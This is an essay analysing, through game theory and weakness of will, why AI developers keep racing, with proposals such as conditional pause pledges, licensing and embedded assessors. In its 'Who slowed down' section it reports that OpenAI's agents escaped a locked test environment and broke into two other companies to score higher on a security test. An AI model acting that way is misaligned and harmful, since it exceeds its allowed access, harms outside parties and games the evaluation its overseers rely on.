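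The timing of changes matters too. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It began applying its safeguards for such models that same month. A company that loosens its rules just before they take effect looks like someone who postpones a diet. But Anthropic said the threats didn't warrant protection against insiders, and people often notice a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it. Earlier revisions had also added new danger thresholds. A pattern of loosening the rules before every major launch would be much stronger evidence of weak will than this one case.

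Another test is whether a company adopts safeguards that rivals can't exploit. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of especially capable models, and they think these steps would burden the company relatively little. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation that would bind everyone, and that Anthropic pushed less than its own reasoning called for, although Amodei has since called for coordinated pacing. If a company agrees that a safeguard would be best, and the safeguard would burden it little, fear of competitors is a poor explanation for not adopting it.

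The most direct test would come if rivals were constrained too. Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models until its safeguards match those of its competitors, if it has strong evidence that all of them can contain catastrophic risks. The July 2026 version of its policy still has a section on such commitments. If that condition is met and Anthropic delays, its explanation will be much more credible. If it rushes ahead, mistrust of its rivals can't be the reason, and investigators would have to find out whether its leaders thought racing was worth it or raced despite knowing they should wait.

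Governments face a similar test when the obstacles they complain about disappear. A party that blames the other side's vetoes for its failure to regulate AI may later win the presidency and enough seats in Congress to pass any bill it likes. If it still judges that regulation would be best but doesn't bring a bill to a vote, nobody else's veto can explain the delay.

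## Which explanation better predicts behaviour

Nobody has yet run these tests on a real developer or government. But the three explanations also predict different responses when actors' circumstances change, and some of those changes have already happened in laboratory games and in earlier disputes over dangerous technologies.

### What each explanation predicts

If inspectors could prove that Birch had slowed down and would stay slow, an Alder that lacked only assurance would slow down too. An Alder driven by private gain would race unless someone also imposed a binding limit on it. A weak-willed Alder would probably launch on schedule, because it would still be tempted to, even without Birch as an excuse.

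Weak will and private gain therefore look alike here, but the rules Alder would accept can help distinguish them. If private gain drives Alder, it will sign a rule that binds both companies, because in the prisoner's dilemma it gets 3 if both pace and 2 if both race. It will refuse a rule that binds only itself. A weak-willed company that understood its own weakness would want to be bound, as Ulysses did, even if Birch were not. Many weak-willed people expect to behave better next time, so refusing the one-sided rule wouldn't prove that Alder was after private gain. A request to be bound alone would be much stronger evidence of weak will.

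The explanations predict different responses to clearer warnings about AI. In the assurance game, bad news makes racing less attractive, so Alder needs less trust in Birch before it slows down, and bad enough news could make it stop even if Birch doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, a warning about harm to bystanders doesn't change Alder's choice, but a warning about harm to Alder itself could turn the situation into an assurance game. A weak-willed Alder already believes it ought to slow down, so a better estimate of the danger should have little effect. A vivid scare might still help, just as a friend's heart attack can get a smoker to quit when statistics didn't.

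Lower costs also affect the actors differently. Suppose a government compensates any developer that slows down alone, so that Alder's payoff if it paces while Birch races rises from 1 to 1.5. In the assurance game, Alder now needs to be only 50% sure that Birch will pace, instead of 67%. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder still races, because racing when Birch races gives it 2. If Alder is weak-willed, the timing of a saving may matter more than its size, so relief this quarter should do more than a larger saving in five years.

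The last change is to remove Alder's rivals. A weak-willed Alder would still carry on, because rivals weren't what kept it from slowing down. If Alder had only lacked assurance that its rivals would slow down too, it would now slow down. An Alder driven by private gain would slow down if the gain came from taking Birch's customers, but not if it came from leaving bystanders to bear the damage.

| Change | Weak will | Lack of assurance | Private gain |
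|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals verifiably slow down | Races on | Slows down | Races on unless bound too |
| Warnings get clearer | Little change, unless the warning is vivid | Needs less trust, and may stop alone | Changes only if the danger is to itself |
| Slowing alone gets a little cheaper | Responds mainly to immediate relief | Needs less trust | Races on |
| No rivals | Races on | Slows down | Depends on who bears the damage |

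### Groups that could lose everything

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues published an experiment in which only the risk of loss differed between groups. They put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If a group's account reached €120, everyone in the group kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing whatever they had left. The risk was 90% for ten of the groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the rest.

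A fair share of the target was €20 each. The table compares paying it with a group in which nobody pays anything:

| Risk if the group falls short | Each keeps if all pay a fair share | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 90% risk this is an assurance game. A student who expects the others to pay exactly their share does best to pay hers, because otherwise she will probably lose everything. But if the others pay nothing, her €20 is wasted. At a 10% risk, missing the target was the sensible outcome, so those groups' only failure was that they contributed money they could have saved.

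The five groups that failed at 90% are harder to explain. They missed only narrowly, and almost every student in them would have been better off if the group had paid a little more. Some may have distrusted the others, and some probably hoped that somebody else would make up the difference. A few may have known what they should do and failed to do it. We can't distinguish these explanations using Milinski's results, but the results do show that similar people succeed or fail depending on what they stand to lose.

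The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) studied a different problem, which is that people often don't know exactly where disaster begins. They put 400 people in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest cost €1 each. Every player received 5 cents for each chip the group contributed. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

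When players knew the threshold, about eight groups in ten avoided the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the exact size of the loss made little difference as long as players knew the threshold. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups usually gave so little that the loss was certain.

Uncertainty about the threshold turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is one chip short, the player who gives that chip saves €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the risk of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who gives the chip, and she gets another 5 cents back, but the chip costs her €1. The group as a whole gains €2 from the same chip.

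Before contributing, players in these groups proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own. When the threshold was uncertain, they still proposed ambitious targets, but they pledged less than their share of the target and gave less than they had pledged. Each player had a straightforward reason to hold back, but an observer who saw only the targets and the contributions might blame weakness of will and conclude that the group knew what was best but lacked the resolve to do it.

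This matters for AI because nobody knows at what level of capability developers would lose control of a system. If that stays true, even developers who agree that the danger is real may each see little benefit to themselves in holding back. Measuring more precisely where the danger starts could do more for cooperation than further proof that it is serious.

Delay makes cooperation harder too. Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues (2013) ran a version of Milinski's game in which groups that reached the target earned a bonus. Seven of ten groups succeeded when the bonus was paid the next day, and four of eleven succeeded when it was paid seven weeks later. When the bonus went into planting oak trees, which would mostly benefit future generations, none of eleven succeeded. Present bias could explain part of this, but so could a preference for money over trees or less concern for future people, and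 acting on either of those isn't weakness of will.

None of these experimenters asked players what they thought they ought to do, so they couldn't have detected weakness of will in Davidson's sense. The players were also individuals with small sums at stake, not companies with investors. An experiment could come closer to testing for weak will by letting each player lock in her contributions at the start, whatever the others did. Players would pay for this option if they mainly feared their own temptation, but not if they feared that others would hold back. For now, the games show that failure doesn't require weak will, so weak will can't be inferred from failure alone.

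### When people did hold back

The costs and benefits of the Montreal Protocol, often presented as a triumph of resolve, were unusually favorable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States, then the biggest consumer of chlorofluorocarbons, gained by acting alone, so it was in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

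Other countries had less to gain, and the treaty changed what they could expect from one another. It took effect only once at least 11 parties representing two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so countries that ratified early would be bound only if enough others joined. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs.

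Resolve seems to have played some part. In the 1970s DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, promised to stop making them if science showed that they were harmful. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel confirmed that the ozone layer was thinning, DuPont announced that it would stop. But it had spent years disputing the evidence, and by then it expected to sell substitutes in a market that the treaty had just created. It may have kept its promise partly because it could now afford to.

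Scientists' restraint over recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, is a better example of resolve. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing certain experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. Berg had already shelved his own plan to put DNA from a tumor virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. As far as anyone knows, the moratorium held until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules.

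No government forced the scientists to wait, and some must have worried that a rival laboratory would publish first. But the pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. The field was small, and anyone who cheated would have had trouble publishing the results. The American agency that funded much of the research soon made its safety rules a condition of funding. Berg's decision shows that one scientist could hold back alone, but the wider pause held when joining meant giving up little and cheating was difficult.

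Restraint over editing human embryos broke down at least once. At an international summit in December 2015, the organizers said that it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A court in Shenzhen later sentenced him to three years in prison.

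He doesn't seem to have been weak-willed, since he publicly defended the work as a way of protecting children from HIV. He also had a private reason to go first, because doing so would make him famous. The rest of the field could disapprove of him but couldn't see what he was doing in time to stop him. Most other scientists seem to have held back, probably because they thought the procedure unsafe and because many countries banned it. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing, which will test that restraint more severely.

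AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helped to found, has collected cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations, in which people passed up a technology that looked feasible and valuable. One is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine makers and governments were under enormous pressure to finish first, and tens of thousands of people volunteered for such trials, but no company used one to win approval for the first vaccines. A theory that competition always wins would not predict this restraint.

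The companies in that race all needed approval from regulators who expected ordinary trials, so a maker that held back didn't have to worry that a rival would win by using a quicker method. Holding back also took little resolve, since many companies would probably have used challenge trials if regulators had encouraged them. The collection can't be used to estimate how often people resist a technology, because AI Impacts went looking for cases of restraint. It shows that restraint does happen, but these cases suggest that firm resolve was rarely enough unless restraint took little sacrifice, rules required it or people could spot cheats.

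### The pause letter of 2023

AI developers faced their first big test in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and for governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly.

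No major developer announced such a pause. That April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he presented this as a fact about its schedule, not as a response to the letter. Governments didn't impose a moratorium either.

Most of the people who declined to pause had never agreed that they should. Amodei wrote in 2026 that the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a later account of an earlier decision, so it should be read with some caution. Still, it gives a reason for rejecting the pause, which is different from agreeing to it and lacking the will to carry it out.

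Musk did sign the letter, and in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, which released its first chatbot that November. Weak will would explain this only if he thought he should hold back even while others went ahead, but the letter asked everyone to pause. Private gain explains it more easily, because a ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI at once, while a newcomer could have spent the six months catching up. But someone who sincerely wanted a joint pause could also have signed, seen that nobody was pausing, and started building.

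### Conditional promises in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development.

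The signers wanted the option of slowing down later. They did not say that their companies should slow down that summer, so an employee who signed and went back to work the next morning was not contradicting the statement. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, was even more careful. OpenAI said that AI progress may "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to work on tools for this "alongside other labs".

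Some signers went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge does nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but it helps in an assurance game, where Alder may not slow down because it doubts that Birch knows Alder is willing to. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

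Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as the "classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone might be safer if all slowed down but any company that slowed alone would risk defeat. Both conditions also hold in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would break away even if it knew the others had slowed. Nobody in the article admits to that, though a company planning to break away would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

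On September 12 Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that three competitors responded within nine hours. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct but added that "the details need working through".

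Only the first step of Amodei's plan, outside evaluators, didn't depend on what others did. He wrote that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If American companies slowed by more than that lead, he expected Chinese projects to pull ahead. Altman's position was less clear. Siddiqui (2026) writes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff that week about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. A few days later, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

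Taken literally, these conditions describe an assurance game. The executives say they prefer joint restraint to a race, but would rather race than hold back alone. Their statements are weak evidence, because they are easy to make and an executive with quite different preferences would have good reason to make them. If Alder is in a prisoner's dilemma, its best outcome is for Birch to slow down while Alder races, so Alder gains if Birch believes its promise of restraint.

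The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that even in an assurance game, a promise to cooperate may carry no information. Suppose Alder has privately decided to race because it doesn't trust Birch. It still gets 2.5 if Birch paces and only 2 if Birch races, so it will promise whatever encourages Birch to pace. Birch knows this, so it learns nothing from the promise. A promise is more convincing if a false one would hurt Alder, for example because inspectors would catch the lie.

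The executives also had an audience besides one another. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on worse terms, with elections 51 days away. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman thought the shift toward safety would have a downside but be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. That confidence is also good for business. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season trick.

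Sacks's dare is a good test of weak will but a poor test of sincerity. A developer that thinks it should slow down only if others do is not insincere when it refuses to slow down alone. Likewise, a country that offers to disarm if its enemy does is not insincere when it keeps its missiles because the enemy has not disarmed.

### Who slowed down

OpenAI had already slowed down for a while before anyone dared it to. On July 21 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its training. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused training frontier models and moved resources to safety.

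OpenAI did this without any binding promise from its competitors. That counts against a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which no company ever slows alone, and against an assurance game in which each company waits for proof that the others will slow too. It better fits the prediction about clearer warnings, because continuing had become more dangerous for OpenAI itself. The company had learned that its own agents could attack outsiders, and it could expect lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation if that happened again. OpenAI may simply have been fixing a security hole before going on.

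One detail supports the weak-will explanation. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", which sounds as if he had accepted a risk in theory but acted on it only once he felt it. Lattris made nearly the same diagnosis of people in general. But Altman also learned new facts that month, so we can't separate the effect of the scare from that of the information.

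For a few weeks others appeared to slow as well. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers have to slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement, although the White House was planning to vet the strongest models before release. Race officials can punish a driver who overtakes, but nobody had that power over AI developers. The lull also may not have been restraint, since the time between releases varies anyway. By September 11 OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan. The launch doesn't show that OpenAI had gone back on its word, since it could have trained the model before the pause, but its customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown.

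Anthropic's record since September is mixed. In early November, ABC News reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). On November 30, Amodei announced a delay in training its next model over safety concerns (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He called a six-week delay "very substantial", and Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

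Suppose an advance that used to take Anthropic 12 months now takes six. Adding the six weeks makes it about seven and a half months, so the company would still be moving around 1.6 times as fast as before. That may be consistent with Amodei's statement in September that progress would still seem fast and that pacing didn't mean halting training. But a reader who took "we must slow the pace" to mean slower than last year would be disappointed.

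Still, losing six weeks sets back a company in a close race, and Anthropic's rivals had not promised to match it. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". So Anthropic went first, which neither a strict prisoner's dilemma nor a need for firm assurance predicts.

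The delay is easier to explain if slowing down no longer put Anthropic at much of a disadvantage. Anthropic was in the lead, and Karpf pointed out in September that it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a market worth $30 trillion. A leader can give up part of its lead for safety without falling behind. A short delay might also reassure investors and help persuade Congress to bind everyone, which would protect Anthropic's position. Or Amodei may have thought delaying was right and been willing to accept the disadvantage. His condition about China gives a way to check these explanations. Anthropic's delays should shrink whenever its rivals catch up if competition sets the limit, but not if the company is following a judgment that it holds whatever others do.

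Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If he is right, Anthropic partly causes the pressure it says it faces, and its restraint could reduce that pressure. Slowing alone would then be more worthwhile than the simple models suggest, because they treat Birch's choice as fixed when Alder makes its own. A few months after the delay, it should be possible to see whether OpenAI and Google used the six weeks to catch up or also delayed.

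### Grading the explanations

The weak-will explanation predicts humanity's collective behaviour poorly. It correctly predicts that people will worry about AI while development continues, but every other explanation predicts this too. It doesn't explain why companies keep mentioning their rivals, or why restraint in earlier cases depended so much on costs and inspection.

The coordination explanation fits the leading AI companies best, though confidence in it is only moderate. Their leaders talk like players in an assurance game, and two of the companies slowed briefly when the danger to themselves rose or slowing became easier. But nobody has yet run the most important test, which is to verifiably restrain all of a leading company's rivals and watch what it does next. If it still raced, private gain would look more likely, and weak will would become a serious possibility too. Weak will already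 deserves more attention where a company neglects an easy safeguard that wouldn't give rivals an advantage.

Private gain probably explains more about companies that are behind, since a pause by the leaders would let them catch up. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from Musk's conduct in 2023, when he had just entered the race. His support for Amodei in September 2026 could mean he had changed his mind or was still behind. Developers in China may not fit any of the three explanations. Berkowitz found no one there with a similar moment of doubt, and a developer that doesn't think it should slow down can't be weak-willed about it and has no slowdown to coordinate.

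Governments are harder to classify. The Trump administration resisted a coordinated slowdown because it didn't want the United States to lose its edge over China, so it was mostly following its own judgment. It also agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A government that lacked assurance would want such a hotline, but a government driven by national advantage might want one too, because it requires so little of either government. Weak will becomes a better explanation when a government has settled on a safety measure that its rivals can't exploit and then fails to fund or enforce it.

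Weak will is most plausible as an explanation of what individuals do. An engineer who concludes that she ought to resign from an AI company but stays for the pay fits Davidson's definition without any theory of group agents. She can resign without waiting for a rival to act, as an Anthropic researcher did, with a public warning, shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. But many who stay believe that they do more good inside, and some of them may be right. Even if all the weak-willed engineers resigned, the companies could hire others, so their weakness doesn't explain why the race continues.

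## What each explanation recommends, and the cost of a wrong diagnosis

On November 30, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took this to mean that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control what they are making. A company that doesn't trust itself needs a way to bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did, while one that doesn't trust its rivals needs a way to check on them.

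### What each remedy does

A weak-willed agent needs help sticking to its decisions, and a well-timed warning can provide it. Suppose Alder's board has resolved to hold back any model that fails a certain test. Somebody could read the resolution aloud just before the board votes on a launch. The directors would learn nothing new, but they would find it harder to ignore what they decided. The board could also bind itself more tightly by giving a committee of outsiders sole power to approve releases, under rules that the directors can change only with a year's notice. Both remedies work only if the directors already think Alder should hold back. If they don't, the reading won't change their votes and they won't set up the committee.

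In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord like this could help a company that wants to be careful but repeatedly fails to be, though it offers much less to one that would be careful if it could see that its rivals were being careful too.

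When a developer gains by putting bystanders at risk, the remedy is to make it pay for the harm or to stop it beforehand. Liability makes it pay, but works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose Alder gains 5 by racing alone and creates a 1% chance of a disaster that would do 2,000 in damage, so the expected damage is 20. The victims could sue for all 2,000, but if Alder is worth only 100, it can't lose more than that. The threat of a lawsuit therefore reduces its expected gain by only 1% of 100, from 5 to 4. That is still more than the 3 it would get if everyone paced, so Alder stays in the prisoner's dilemma even though it is fully liable.

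Licensing doesn't depend on what Alder can pay, because the regulator acts before a disaster. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes one such scheme in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Before taking a potentially dangerous step, a developer would have to give a government body a safety case (a detailed argument that the step is safe), and going ahead without approval would be illegal. He thinks the safety case should be at least as detailed as those required for nuclear power and commercial flight. Licensing and audits fail when the examiners understand less than the people they examine, or hope to work for them later.

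Some developers race because they don't believe in the danger. Carlsmith points out that such a developer would race whatever the others did and wouldn't want a joint slowdown, so it is in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Evidence might change its mind, preferably evidence from a test whose result both sides agreed in advance to accept.

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about what to do. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, each year of delay leaves people exposed to them. For someone who counts only the lives of people alive today, a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival,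 the threshold is about 0.1 points. If a year's delay would cut the risk by half a point, these two people will disagree about whether to wait. Deliberation may not bring them to agree, but a parliament that has heard both can settle the matter with a vote. The danger is that a side that benefits from delay can keep asking for another study before the vote.

### A conditional pledge among three developers

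Lack of assurance calls for verification, and for promises that bind only if others keep theirs. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar consider a limit like one Amodei proposed in November. Under it, a developer that trained a much more capable model would wait 60 days before using it to help build the next one. The numbers below show what each choice is worth to Alder, and they are the same for the other two.

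| Alder's two rivals | Alder waits | Alder races |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 | 2.5 |
| One waits | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Neither waits | 1 | 2 |

Alder wants to wait only if both rivals do. Without a pledge, it would have to be about 77% sure that each rival will wait, assuming the two decide independently.

The pledge takes effect only when all three have signed it and outside assessors have confirmed that they can see what they need to in each company. Alder therefore risks nothing by signing. If Birch or Cedar refuses, Alder can still race and gets 2, as it would have anyway. If both sign, it gets 3.

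The assessors work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They read the logs of the computers that run the new model and check that for 60 days nobody uses it to make later models more capable. They tell the other companies only whether Alder is complying. Birch learns that Alder is waiting but not how good Alder's model is, because knowing that might give Birch a new reason to hurry.

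The hardest part of their job is deciding what counts as safety work. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Anthropic's own voluntary wait still lets staff use the new model for safety and security work. The exception is sensible, but much research makes models both safer and more capable, and a company in a hurry will classify all of it as safety work.

Cedar may leave the pledge if it gives 60 days' notice and keeps waiting until the notice runs out. After that, Alder and Birch are free too, and they will probably race, because with only one rival waiting, racing yields 2.2 and waiting yields 1.5. Cedar can foresee this, so it has to compare the 3 it gets by staying with the 2 it would get once all three are racing. If it cheats instead of giving notice, the assessors announce the breach and the other two are free immediately.

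Now suppose Cedar is an opportunist that values racing at 4 a year if the others wait. It will still sign, since signing brings 3 and refusing brings 2. If the pledge has three years left and the assessors catch cheats within three months, Cedar would gain 0.25 by cheating and then lose 1 a year for two and three-quarter years, so it complies. But in the last three months, it would gain 0.25 by cheating and lose nothing. Alder and Birch know this and plan to race in those months themselves, which leaves Cedar no reason to comply in the three months before that, and so on back to the start. A pledge that renews automatically until somebody gives notice avoids this problem because it has no final three months. Carlsmith similarly warns against picturing restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability.

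The pledge also fails if all three would rather race together than wait together, because nobody would sign it. And it doesn't bind a fourth developer. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a 60-day wait for each major model could soon use up that lead. The three could agree to suspend the pledge if an outsider came within three months of them, but then anyone who wanted to race would have a reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress.

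In the United States the pledge might also be illegal, because agreements between competitors to hold back their products can violate antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the fear of an investigation may deter companies even from cooperation that clearly does good. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks the law might prevent a coordinated, verified pause. One fix, proposed in Lawfare, is for American regulators to issue guidance saying that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it automatically. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, describes four versions of a joint pause. One is purely voluntary, and in another a single auditor tests several developers' models and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the fourth version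 the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities, which would largely remove the antitrust problem and also bind companies that never wanted to sign.

### Waiting alone

Suppose Alder instead promises to wait whatever the others do. If they race, Alder gets 1 instead of 2. But the promise changes the choice that Birch and Cedar face. Neither has any reason to wait while Alder is racing, but once Alder has committed to waiting, Birch does best to wait if it is at least 58% sure that Cedar will. So a unilateral pledge is a gamble that works when the other two already nearly trust each other. Alder can make the pledge without anyone's agreement, so it can't use the lack of an agreement as an excuse for not making it.

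That last feature matters if Alder is weak-willed, because the company could spend a year negotiating the terms of a conditional pledge while it keeps racing and blames Birch's lawyers for the delay.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of holding back alone. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead" by using the time to work on safety, which it can do without falling behind only for as long as the lead lasts. Or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else will.

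Anthropic seems to be giving up some of its lead over rivals. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Acting alone, the company will wait roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as its chief executive recommends for everyone. A company that lacks assurance that its rivals will also wait would behave this way, but so would a weak-willed one that sets a strict standard and follows an easy one. The two explanations will be easier to tell apart once rivals adopt a wait of their own. Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so they don't bind the company's future choices.

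### Where current proposals fit

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Cause it mainly addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, by choice | Weak will | Nobody enforces it |
| Assessors inside companies | Companies that invite them | Lack of assurance | The company sets the terms |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier developers, by law | External costs and lack of assurance | Rivals abroad |
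| OpenAI's shared limits | Nobody yet | Lack of assurance | No named enforcer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | External costs and ignorance | No limit on speed |
| Illinois audit law | Large developers | External costs | First audits in 2028 |
| Manchester Compact | Governments that join | Disagreement and lack of assurance | No agreed threshold |

Amodei's outline is the most ambitious of these. Companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, which is often long before customers see it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. In September Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. According to Parekh, he now prefers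 blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer instead of just slowing them down.

Parekh thinks this is close to a license to train. It would be a large power, and Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials don't use it arbitrarily or in secret. He has reason to worry, since Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and delayed the full rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with few rules and little transparency.

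His main argument is that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would get rules that suit them and hurt smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

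Sacks is right that a fixed compliance cost would weigh more on smaller companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 4% for one that takes in $500 million. But Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare most of the small models Sacks has in mind. His objection is stronger for a challenger that has nearly caught up, because it would face the full cost just when it began to threaten the leaders. Congress could reduce that problem by paying for the tests and not letting the leaders write the thresholds. A law can benefit Anthropic and still solve a coordination problem, so the company's motives don't show whether the diagnosis is right.

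Embedded assessors are the part of the plan closest to the three-company pledge. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In October Anthropic gave staff of the evaluation group METR this kind of access. By its own account, Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Bank supervisors have legal authority, but these assessors have access only because the companies allow it. At present, if they find that one company has broken a promise, there are no automatic consequences for the others.

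The state laws are modest by comparison. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the fine alone will hardly affect its decisions. The reports may matter more, because they give voters, insurers and rivals facts they wouldn't otherwise have. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could catch managers like Cedar's, who re-examine only the tests their models fail. But a developer can train and release several models between audits.

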